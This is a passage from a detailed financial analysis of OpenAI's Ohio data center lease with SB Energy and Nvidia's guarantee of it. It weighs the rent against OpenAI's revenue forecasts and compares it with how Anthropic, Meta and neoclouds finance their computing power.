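Adding the figures would be right in one case, if OpenAI supplied the chips for part of its Oracle capacity. It would then owe Nvidia for the chips as well as Oracle for the capacity. Some Oracle customers do supply their own chips. Sherwood News' *Oracle is trying really hard to convince investors* reported in June that $75 billion of Oracle's backlog was either prepaid or involved "customer-supplied hardware", but Oracle did not name the customers.

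#### How the Ohio arrangement compares

Unlike Oracle's price, the Ohio rent doesn't include chips, so adding the cost of chips to the rent doesn't count them twice. Five years of Ohio rent on one IT-GW is about $12 billion. Chips add $37.5 billion and electricity about $2 billion, for a total of roughly $52 billion, compared with $67 billion at Oracle.

The real gap is smaller, because the Ohio figure leaves out staff, cooling and the interest on any money OpenAI borrows for chips. Still, it may explain why OpenAI would want to lease its own buildings. Doing so might save several billion dollars per gigawatt by cutting out the cloud company's profit, but OpenAI has to raise most of the money at the start, while Oracle lets it pay over five years.

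### Which bills come due before the Ohio rent

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SB Energy expects to record only about $1 billion of its $439 billion backlog as revenue within 24 months. SB Energy's September filing therefore implies almost no Ohio rent before the second half of 2028. By then, OpenAI will have been paying most of its other suppliers for years.

| Period | Main payments to other companies | Ohio rent, yearly rate |
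|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras; the first large payments to Oracle; Microsoft's revenue share | None |
| 2028 to 2030 | About $60 billion a year to Oracle; Microsoft and Amazon; the revenue share, unless it reaches its limit; chips for Ohio | $1.9 billion, rising to $10.7 billion |
| 2031 and 2032 | The last Oracle payments, unless OpenAI renews; more chips for Ohio | $15.1 billion, rising to $19.5 billion |

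The $60 billion a year for Oracle assumes that OpenAI pays evenly over five years, but the payments will grow as Oracle finishes its buildings. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity to all its customers in the quarter to August, almost three times as much as in the quarter before. It expects at least $30 billion of free cash flow in the year to May 2029. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, so that forecast depends on OpenAI paying Oracle very large sums in the same months that the first Ohio building is due to open.

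#### When the Microsoft money is due

Microsoft's results suggest that OpenAI accounts for at least roughly $217 billion of its backlog, though Microsoft doesn't publish a payment schedule for OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that the backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, and that it would have grown 25% without OpenAI. The backlog a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' part grew to about $461 billion, which leaves $217 billion for OpenAI. Any OpenAI contracts in the earlier total would make its present part larger. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earlier call, gives OpenAI's share as 45% at the end of 2025.

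Microsoft also said that all these commitments averaged 2.3 years. If the other customers' contracts averaged two years, OpenAI's would average about three, so a typical dollar would be due around the middle of 2029. Even if the others averaged only one year, OpenAI's would average about five. Either way, most of OpenAI's Azure payments should come due before the Ohio campus is full.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog probably isn't due immediately. About 30% of the total backlog should become revenue within 12 months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. If OpenAI's share came due at the same rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft at least $65 billion in that year, nearly four times what it spent with Microsoft in 2025.

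The timing of these payments helps SB Energy, because the Oracle contract should be ending and the revenue share to Microsoft should have stopped by the time the Ohio rent nears $20 billion a year. OpenAI could then move work from Oracle's data centers to Ohio and let the Oracle contract lapse. That would help only if OpenAI's need for computing had stopped growing, and OpenAI is planning for it to keep growing. OpenAI would also first have to survive 2028 to 2030, when its largest cloud bills coincide with its first chip purchases for Ohio.

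### Whom OpenAI would pay first

No public document sets the order in which OpenAI must pay its suppliers, and it isn't known whether any of them holds OpenAI's property as security. Outside bankruptcy, a company short of cash mostly decides whom to pay, and usually starts with the suppliers it can't do without.

For OpenAI, those are the companies whose computers are running ChatGPT at the time. A cloud company that cut off OpenAI for not paying could stop much of its revenue at once. A finished Ohio building full of OpenAI's chips would be just as important to keep, but a newly opened one with no chips yet would be much easier to give up.

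Nvidia's guarantee gives OpenAI some comfort that SB Energy's lenders will get their money even if the rent is late. But OpenAI would then owe that money to Nvidia, whose chips it needs at nearly every other site. Defaulting on the nine buildings that Nvidia has backed would be risky while OpenAI is asking Nvidia for more systems.

In bankruptcy, SB Energy would be at a disadvantage against the cloud companies. The legal cap on a landlord's claim applies to leases of real estate, and a cloud contract is normally a service. Suppose OpenAI failed with two years left on the Oracle contract and 18 years left on the first nine Ohio buildings, and Oracle could resell its capacity at half price:

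| | Still to be paid | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $120 billion | $60 billion |
| SB Energy, nine buildings | $186 billion | $28 billion |

SB Energy would be owed about 60% of the remaining payments due to it and Oracle, but it would hold only about a third of their combined claims. If both ranked as ordinary unsecured creditors, they would share whatever was left in proportion to those claims. This is only an illustration, because Oracle's contract might limit its damages in some other way. Unlike Oracle, SB Energy could also turn to Nvidia for the nine buildings.

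In a bad year, some suppliers might let OpenAI pay late or take shares instead of cash, which would leave more money for rent. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Nvidia and Amazon are investors too, so they would lose the value of their shares as well as a customer if OpenAI went bankrupt. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue goes to related parties such as Microsoft, The Next Web reported, citing the March balance sheet. SB Energy's lenders have less reason to wait, because they have no stake in OpenAI's growth and SB Energy's loan payments are due whether or not OpenAI has paid its rent.

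## Whether OpenAI's forecasts would cover the rent

OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. If it earned that much, the rent on the nine Ohio buildings that Nvidia has guaranteed would take about 3% of its revenue. If sales stayed at their late-2026 level of about $50 billion a year, the same rent would take 21%, and rent and chips together would take about 91%. OpenAI's yearly revenue has kept up with its forecasts so far. But it has raised its estimate of 2026 cash burn three times, from $8 billion to $45 billion.

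### What OpenAI expects to earn and spend

The longest-range figures come from OpenAI's July 2026 presentation. Stan relays the Financial Times' account of it, in which revenue grows almost tenfold in four years. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, adds a five-year revenue total. The newer figures for 2026 and 2027 come from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) for cash burn and from Dina for revenue.

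| Forecast | Amount | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | December 2026 |
| Revenue in 2027 | About $105 billion | December 2026 |
| Revenue in 2030 | $350 billion | September 2026 |
| Total revenue, 2026 to 2030 | About $840 billion | September 2026 |
| Cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | December 2026 |
| Cash burn in 2027 | $40 billion | December 2026 |
| Total negative free cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion | September 2026 |

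EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) says the $105 billion could be revenue for all of 2027 or an annualized rate. It is probably full-year revenue, since Dina compares it with the $35 billion for 2026. To bring in $105 billion in 2027 from a starting annualized rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have to increase its sales by about 11% every month, reaching an annualized $175 billion by December. It grew faster than that between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its sales have been flat since September.

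Even if revenue tripled in 2027, OpenAI would burn almost as much cash as in 2026. On these forecasts, its cash spending would rise from about $80 billion to $145 billion, which would use up 93 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI still spent the planned $145 billion, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. It would actually spend somewhat less, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power and it could cut research.

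It is also unclear when OpenAI now expects to stop burning cash. In February it forecast a $39 billion cash surplus for 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. But subtracting the $85 billion of burn forecast for 2026 and 2027 from the five-year total of $278 billion leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. If OpenAI still expects the 2030 surplus, it would have to burn $232 billion in 2028 and 2029. It seems more likely that OpenAI has lowered or postponed the surplus, or that the $278 billion leaves out years with positive cash flow. The total is also older than the forecasts for 2026 and 2027, so OpenAI may have changed it since.

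Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI expects to burn cash fastest from 2028, when the first Ohio rent comes due.

### Where the revenue would come from

The most detailed breakdown is from February, when OpenAI forecast just over $280 billion of revenue for 2030:

| Source of revenue | 2030 forecast | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $150 billion | 53% |
| ChatGPT for businesses | $70 billion | 25% |
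| API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software | $47.5 billion | 17% |
| Hardware and other new products | $15 billion | 5% |

OpenAI has not made public which of these would supply the extra $68 billion in its July forecast.

The consumer figure depends on more users and more money from each. ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI was aiming for 2.75 billion by 2030. If it reached that target and a tenth of users paid $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT's standard plan, subscriptions would bring in $66 billion a year. The other $84 billion would have to come from more expensive plans or from advertising, which the consumer figure presumably includes because the forecast doesn't list it separately. If advertising supplied the full $84 billion, OpenAI would need about $34 a year from each user who doesn't pay. Its advertising business brought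 in an annualized $3 billion in late 2026, so it would have to grow to 28 times that size.

The business forecast looks more believable, although it requires revenue from ChatGPT for businesses to double every year for five years, from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion. OpenAI told Forlini that the annualized revenue of its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But 鲍 reports that OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and from cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Business customers could therefore use far more of OpenAI's computing power without paying much more.

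OpenAI's first hardware device could ship in spring 2027. Hardware is the least certain of the four sources, but it makes up only 5% of the forecast total.

### How earlier forecasts compare with results

OpenAI's revenue forecasts have a better record than its critics expected. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025) called a forecast of $129 billion in 2029 "fantasy" because revenue would have to double every year for five years. At that pace, OpenAI would have earned about $15 billion in 2026, but it is on course to earn $35 billion. It now needs to grow by about 55% a year to reach $129 billion by 2029.

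OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue forecast by $100 million and should beat February's $30 billion forecast for 2026 by about $5 billion. The exception so far is November's shortfall of about 20% in annualized revenue.

OpenAI has raised its forecast for 2030 revenue as its revenue has grown. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports a forecast of about $200 billion from that summer's investor documents. The forecast was over $280 billion in February 2026 and $350 billion in July, a rise of 75% in about a year.

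The cash flow forecasts have been much less reliable. The Decoder published three successive versions, which the table compares with the latest figures. A minus sign means OpenAI would burn cash.

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in the third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 | Result or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −$7 billion | −$9 billion | −$8 billion | −$8.5 billion |
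| 2026 | −$8 billion | −$17 billion | −$25 billion | −$45 billion |
| 2027 | −$20 billion | −$35 billion | −$57 billion | −$40 billion |
| 2028 | −$11 billion | −$47 billion | −$85 billion | Not public |
| 2029 | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | −$51 billion | Not public |
| 2030 | +$41 billion | +$38 billion | +$39 billion | Not public |

Within about a year, OpenAI raised its forecast of the cash it would burn from 2026 through 2029 from $27 billion to $107 billion, and then to $218 billion. Each time, it kept its forecast for 2030 at around $40 billion of positive cash flow. OpenAI has mostly predicted the current year well and later years badly, but in 2026 it got the current year wrong too.

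Stan points out that the July total of $278 billion was $27 billion better than OpenAI's May projection, but the February figures for the same five years add up to a net burn of $179 billion. The July forecast was therefore probably worse than February's, unless the two count cash differently.

OpenAI has sold more than it expected and still has less spare cash, because it spends the extra revenue, and more, on computing power. That should worry SB Energy's lenders more than a revenue shortfall would, because higher sales won't help pay the rent if OpenAI keeps expanding in response. In the summer of 2025, according to Smith, OpenAI planned to burn 57 cents of cash for each dollar of revenue in 2026. It is now on course to burn $1.29.

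OpenAI could still cut research to pay the rent. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that the company could break even if it wanted to. In February, OpenAI planned to spend nearly $440 billion on training new models through 2030. Cutting that by 5% would free about $22 billion, enough to pay a year's rent on all 17 Ohio buildings.

The lease itself could also make costs more predictable. In 2025, OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 33% instead of the planned 46%. The Decoder reports that demand was higher than OpenAI had expected and that the company had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. A company that already had data centers under lease would have to buy less capacity this way.

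### HSBC's funding gap, and what has changed since

In November 2025, analysts at HSBC, the British bank, estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 to pay for its computing plans. This was nine months before the Ohio lease, so the estimate doesn't include it. The main assumptions were:

- OpenAI's cloud and AI infrastructure would cost $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, according to Fortune (2025).
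- Revenue would exceed $200 billion by 2030, according to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*.
- ChatGPT would have about 3 billion users by 2030, and the share who pay would rise from 5% to at least 10%. OpenAI's share of the market would fall from 71% to 56%, not counting Google's Gemini. These figures are from ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030*.
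- OpenAI could draw on $26 billion from Nvidia and from sales of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused debt and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion of cash, according to Techzine. A safety buffer of $10 billion would raise the gap to $217 billion.

HSBC's model includes a data center rental bill of $620 billion, which Fortune reports without a period and Techzine describes as the yearly cost of 36 gigawatts. Techzine adds that only a third of that capacity would be running by 2030. The yearly reading makes sense because it works out at about $17 billion per gigawatt, not far above the roughly $13 billion OpenAI seems to be paying Oracle. HSBC's "rent" therefore includes the computers and isn't comparable to the Ohio rent of about $2.5 billion per IT-GW.

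HSBC's cost estimate still looks accurate, since OpenAI estimated in July that computing and infrastructure would cost $856 billion. The bank was less accurate about how much OpenAI could raise. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, more than half the funding gap, although some of that came from Nvidia and HSBC had already counted it.

OpenAI's own forecasts provide a rough update:

| | Amount |
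|---|---|
| Cash at the end of September 2026, according to OpenAI | $130 billion |
| Expected burn from October 2026 through 2027 | About $54 billion |
| Left at the start of 2028 | About $76 billion |
| Expected burn from 2028 through 2030 | $193 billion |
| Gap by the end of 2030 | About $117 billion |

This calculation mixes the July and December forecasts and assumes that the $278 billion covers all five years. On that basis, OpenAI would need to raise about another round the size of March's. That seems achievable if its sales grow tenfold, as forecast.

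The gap is very sensitive to revenue. If sales from 2027 through 2030 fell 10% short of OpenAI's forecast and the company didn't cut spending, it would lose about $80 billion and the gap would be just under $200 billion, close to HSBC's figure. Investors would probably also be less willing to fund the company after the shortfall.

#### What lenders are asking for

Lenders seem less optimistic than OpenAI. SB Energy is negotiating a loan of several billion dollars for another data center that OpenAI would rent, where OpenAI wants to install about 300 megawatts of its own Jalapeño chips. The interest rate under discussion is in the high teens, according to one person with knowledge of the talks cited in 新浪财经's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Another person said the two sides hadn't settled the rate.

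At an interest rate of 17% instead of 8%, the example loan on an average Ohio building would cost SB Energy about $1.3 billion a year, more than the building's average rent.

The comparison probably exaggerates how risky OpenAI's credit is, because construction loans usually cost more than long-term debt and lenders may be worried about chips that haven't yet shipped in volume. But Nvidia has little reason to guarantee a building full of competing chips, so the talks offer the closest thing to a market price for OpenAI's promise to pay without Nvidia's support, and at that price the Ohio campus would not be financially viable.

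### Testing the rent against revenue

The calculations below compare the Ohio costs with OpenAI's revenue if it stays at $50 billion a year, if it reaches $150 billion by 2028 and then stops growing, and if it meets the company's forecasts.

The test relies on these assumptions:

- SB Energy keeps to its schedule, with 0.8 IT-GW open in 2028, 4.25 IT-GW in 2030 and 8 IT-GW in 2032.
- Rent is flat, at the average implied by SB Energy's whole backlog, and OpenAI pays it for the full year.
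- OpenAI's forecast for 2028 is about $150 billion. The company hasn't published one, but the other forecasts leave about $349 billion for 2028 and 2029 together, and 2028 should be the smaller of the two.
- Revenue in 2032 is $350 billion, the same as the forecast for 2030, because OpenAI has published nothing for later years.

| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $2.0 billion | $10.6 billion | $20.0 billion |
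| Share of revenue, if revenue stays at $50 billion | 4% | 21% | 40% |
| Share of revenue, if revenue reaches $150 billion | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| Share of revenue, if OpenAI meets its forecasts | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If rent started lower and rose by 2.5% a year, the worst figure in the table would be 32% instead of 40%.

OpenAI could afford the first building in every case. By 2032, the rent would be a heavy burden if OpenAI had stopped growing in 2026, but a modest one if its sales had tripled.

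#### Adding the chips

The chip costs are based on the middle of Nvidia's price range, $175 billion for 4.25 IT-GW, spread over an assumed life of five years. That adds $6.6 billion in 2028, $35 billion in 2030 and $65.9 billion in 2032.

| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent and chips | $8.6 billion | $45.6 billion | $85.9 billion |
| Share of revenue, if revenue stays at $50 billion | 17% | 91% | 172% |
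| Share of revenue, if revenue reaches $150 billion | 6% | 30% | 57% |
| Share of revenue, if OpenAI meets its forecasts | 6% | 13% | 25% |

Including chips roughly quadruples the share of OpenAI's revenue that the site takes. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour would add only $3.5 billion in 2032. If OpenAI bought the chips outright, the systems for the 1.8 gigawatts of IT capacity due to open in 2030 would cost about half of that year's revenue, even if revenue reached $150 billion.

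OpenAI would never spend 172% of its revenue on one site. If its sales stopped growing, it would leave some of the buildings empty or find someone else to use them. Chips would be the larger cost if OpenAI kept growing, but it can decide each year how many to buy. Once a building opens, OpenAI owes the rent for 20 years, so rent would be harder to cut if growth stopped.

#### How much growth OpenAI needs

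OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 32% a year to go from an annualized $50 billion at the end of 2026 to $150 billion in 2030. That seems quite likely for a company whose revenue nearly tripled in 2026, but it isn't guaranteed, since revenue was also flat for two months. Reaching $350 billion would take growth of about 63% a year, which few companies of that size have managed.

With $150 billion in revenue, OpenAI could easily pay the Ohio rent, but it probably couldn't pay for everything else it has planned. In 2030 it would also owe Oracle about $60 billion. Payments to Oracle and the Ohio costs, including chips, would take 70% of its revenue before it paid Microsoft, Amazon or its own staff. It would have to cut something, and the chips for new Ohio buildings would be among the easiest cuts because it would not have ordered them all yet.

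OpenAI's finances would also be tight under its forecasts. If it reached its target of 30 gigawatts by 2030, revenue of $350 billion would be about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Rent, chips and electricity in Ohio would cost about $11 billion per IT-GW a year. At that cost, the revenue from an average gigawatt would leave almost nothing for staff, research or other expenses.

This comparison is rough, because the 30 gigawatts is a target and may include power for cooling. If OpenAI earned $350 billion with only 20 gigawatts, each gigawatt would bring in $17.5 billion and the Ohio site could make a healthy profit. But the comparison shows why OpenAI could meet its revenue forecast and still burn cash. Over the five years to 2030, it expects to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and to earn about $840 billion. Stan notes that OpenAI's partners are financing much of the construction,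 so not all of that spending would come out of OpenAI's own cash during those years.

### What falling computing prices would do

With a 20-year lease, OpenAI takes the risk that market rents will fall. If they halved after the full campus opened, OpenAI would be paying about $10 billion a year more than a competitor that signed a new lease for similar space. Its promise to reimburse Nvidia would also make it hard for OpenAI to leave the guaranteed buildings.

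Cheaper chips could make up for this, since OpenAI will buy several generations of them during the lease. A fall of about 15% in chip prices would save OpenAI as much as it would lose by paying twice the market rent. The lease fixes only the rent, which is a smaller part of the site's cost than the chips, so OpenAI would still benefit if chip prices fell.

Better chips could also help OpenAI, because it pays rent by the gigawatt. If a new generation of chips did three times as much computing with the same electricity, the rent per unit of computing would fall by two-thirds.

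But OpenAI's competitors would also have the better chips and would probably lower their prices. The table assumes that output per gigawatt triples, that customers use all of it, and that OpenAI starts from revenue of $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Costs stay at about $11 billion.

| Fall in the price of each unit of computing | Revenue per gigawatt | Rent as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $17.5 billion | 14% |
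| 67% | $11.7 billion | 21% |
| 80% | $7.0 billion | 36% |

OpenAI would make a large profit on each gigawatt if prices fell by half, but it would lose about $4 billion a year per gigawatt if they fell by 80%. The chips would account for most of that loss. OpenAI could then keep its old chips for longer, but they would use three times as much electricity and space for the same work.

Falling prices would therefore hurt OpenAI if they came from a surplus of computing power, but help it if they came from better technology and brought in many new customers. Some signs of a surplus appeared in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. Brokers were also seeing AI startups quietly look for someone to take over their excess rented servers, according to The Information's *Some AI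 Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

These reports are a reason to be less confident in the high chip rental prices behind Huang's argument about reletting. But a surplus that appeared within weeks could disappear before the first Ohio building opens in 2028, and a 472-megawatt building would need larger tenants than small startups.

Cheaper hardware would help OpenAI less if it came from anyone but Nvidia. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip to lower its hardware costs and improve its margins, and expects to receive large numbers of them from late 2027. But Nvidia has exclusivity in the first nine Ohio buildings, so if Jalapeño or a competitor's chip turned out to be much cheaper to run, OpenAI would generally have to install it elsewhere while still paying rent on those buildings.

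## How other AI companies finance computing power

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also relies on financially stronger companies to support the debt that pays for its computing power. By August 2026, lenders had committed almost $50 billion to chips and data centers for Anthropic, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of the deals by the research group Epoch AI. Broadcom or Google supported about 90% of that debt.

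In the Ohio deal, as in the others, an AI lab promises future payments, a landlord or supplier borrows against them, and a company with stronger credit backs the deal. But the Ohio deal is far larger, its lease runs longer, and Nvidia would probably take more of the first loss than other guarantors do.

| Deal | Who builds or buys, and borrows | Who rents | Who guarantees | Who probably loses first after a default |
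|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, first nine buildings | SB Energy | OpenAI | Nvidia | Nvidia, after OpenAI's deposit |
| Anthropic's chips | A company set up for the deal | Anthropic | Broadcom, for most of the debt | That company's owner, then its junior lenders |
| Anthropic's data centers | Developers at five sites | Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic | Google, in part | Google, within limits that vary by site |
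| Neocloud leases | Landlords | Newer cloud companies | Nvidia | Nvidia, up to a cap |
| Meta's Hyperion campus | A company set up for the deal | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Oracle's sites for OpenAI | Oracle and its landlords | OpenAI, through Oracle | Oracle | Oracle |

### Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, a group led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone agreed to provide about $35 billion for AI chips that Anthropic would use. The chips are TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom's help. Anthropic couldn't buy them itself because it had no credit rating and banks wouldn't lend it that much, according to The Decoder. Google and Broadcom didn't want the chips on their own balance sheets. Morgan Stanley helped set up a separate company that borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

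Epoch AI describes three layers of debt. The owner's stake comes from 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Owner's stake (Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo) | $0.8 billion | None | No |

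If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the chips. The senior lenders get the sale money first. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay them in full, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders and Atlas SP get only what is left of the sale money after the senior lenders are repaid.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion:

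| The chips sell for | Atlas SP loses | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $25 billion |

The real amounts should be smaller because the lenders are paying out the money in about 16 installments as the chips arrive, and Anthropic will be repaying the first installments before the lenders pay out the last. Broadcom's exposure should fall to zero within five years.

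#### What Broadcom's credit was worth

The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to an A2 lender, because the gap also reflects that A2 lenders are repaid first.

If Anthropic repaid the whole debt in equal installments over five years, it would pay about $8.2 billion a year, assuming a rate of about 5% on the A1 layer. If the rate were 8.5% on the whole debt, it would pay $8.8 billion a year. Broadcom's support therefore seems to save Anthropic at most about $600 million a year.

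The support probably did more to increase the size of the loan. The junior lenders put up $4.5 billion, and it is doubtful that anyone would have lent the other $30 billion on the same terms without it. Some of the investors bidding for the debt had not seen Anthropic's financial results, according to the Financial Times, as cited by 张 in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*. Broadcom's results were available to them.

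The 8.5% rate is still much lower than the high-teens rate under discussion for the data center that would hold OpenAI's Jalapeño chips. At 17%, Anthropic's chips would cost it $10.8 billion a year. Lenders may trust Anthropic more, but they also face construction risk at the Jalapeño site, and the market had worsened since June. Parekh notes that CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15% by late October, so OpenAI may not be the main reason for the high rate.

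#### Whether Broadcom can afford it

Broadcom is a weaker guarantor than Nvidia. In early May it had $19.6 billion of cash and $65 billion of debt. In the example above, if the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom's payment would use half of its cash. S&P judged that the guarantee would be mildly negative for Broadcom's credit.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March, according to a person who had spoken with the company's executives. 张 reports that Tan changed his mind partly because Nvidia was already using its money and credit to speed up chip sales, and Broadcom risked falling behind. If that account is right, competition between chipmakers is making guarantees more common, and labs can bargain for them.

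Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for AI labs, including OpenAI, through 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. OpenAI could use the program to pay for its own Broadcom chips at other sites.

### Anthropic's data centers

Anthropic also needs somewhere to put the chips. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Dividing the debt at each site by its capacity gives a comparison with Ohio:

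| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
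| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 billion |

Lake Mariner is the site most like the one in Ohio. TeraWulf is building it and has promised to fund its completion. Fluidstack will rent each building for ten years from its delivery and can extend the lease twice, for five years each. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Google's support begins with the lease, as Nvidia's does in Ohio. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

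Lenders charged 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner despite Google's support. Epoch AI attributes this partly to possible construction delays and to the limits on what Google would pay. SB Energy would have to pay lenders a similar rate for the same risks, so the 8% in the Ohio loan example looks realistic.

The amount of the Ohio loan looks less certain. Borrowing 80% of the cost of the Ohio buildings would mean $15.7 billion of debt per IT-GW, more than at any of these five sites. If lenders provided only the five-site average of $10.6 billion per IT-GW, SB Energy and its investors would have to supply about $72 billion for the full campus. SB Energy's public offering was meant to raise only $5 billion to $7 billion.

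That comparison may be too pessimistic. Some of the five sites may be cheaper to build. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee may also cover more of each lease than Google's does, and lenders would probably lend more against it.

#### Does this mean money isn't the bottleneck?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of AI computing in the near term. When Anthropic announced its expansion in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, but lenders committed more than five times that amount. By May 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, which should make later deals easier.

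This is good evidence that lenders will accept a lab's long-term promises when a supplier backs them. It is much weaker evidence of the lab's own credit, since only the $4.5 billion junior layer lacked that backing. The study also came out in August, before neocloud shares and bonds fell in the autumn. The Ohio campus would be a much harder test, because it would have more than five times the capacity of the five sites combined.

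### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used a similar structure for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana but supplied the guarantee itself. 张 describes a $27.3 billion deal with private credit from the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta promised to protect the asset's value, and the bonds then traded at about the same level as Meta's own.

A tenant's guarantee would be of little use if the tenant went bankrupt, so Meta's presumably covers the risk that Meta stays solvent but leaves, and the buildings turn out to be worth less than lenders expected. OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia covers the same risk in Ohio. But SB Energy's lenders also need protection in case OpenAI runs out of money, and OpenAI can't provide that itself.

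Meta's credit also gives it more freedom to choose suppliers. It didn't need a chipmaker's guarantee, so it had no reason to make the kind of promise OpenAI made in Ohio, which gave one supplier exclusive use of the site.

### Nvidia's support for neoclouds

Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia was guaranteeing some of their data center leases before it backed OpenAI's. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia said it could owe at most $3.5 billion on those guarantees.

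That amount has since grown quickly. By 25 October, the ceiling on all of Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Ohio accounts for $105 billion of that. The remaining $13 billion, presumably mostly for neoclouds, is almost four times the earlier figure.

Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by then. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Ohio guarantees have not taken effect and the others are still small.

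Nvidia's larger promises to neoclouds are agreements to rent up to $36 billion of computing capacity from them over several years, starting in its fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. A neocloud can take back that capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes.

For example, suppose Nvidia promised to rent $1 billion of capacity a year. In a strong market, the neocloud might sell $800 million of it to other customers, leaving Nvidia to pay for $200 million. In a slump, Nvidia might have to pay the full $1 billion just as its chip sales were falling. The Ohio guarantee carries the same risk, but Nvidia's payments to the neocloud could start earlier.

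#### Why the $170 billion figure is misleading

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a much higher total. According to Parekh, it consists of $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments. Nvidia's quarterly report lists four items that add up to exactly $164.5 billion:

- $105 billion for the Ohio guarantee
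- $36 billion for cloud capacity
- $20 billion for data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to third parties
- $3.5 billion for guarantees of neocloud leases

The total therefore seems to include OpenAI's lease from SB Energy in Ohio. Without that lease, Nvidia had about $67 billion at stake in July. Some of the leases Nvidia plans to pass on may go to companies that aren't neoclouds.

#### Whether Nvidia will keep doing this

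Shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15% to 20% in one week in October. If one of the three failed, Nvidia could have to honor its promises involving that company well before the first Ohio building opened.

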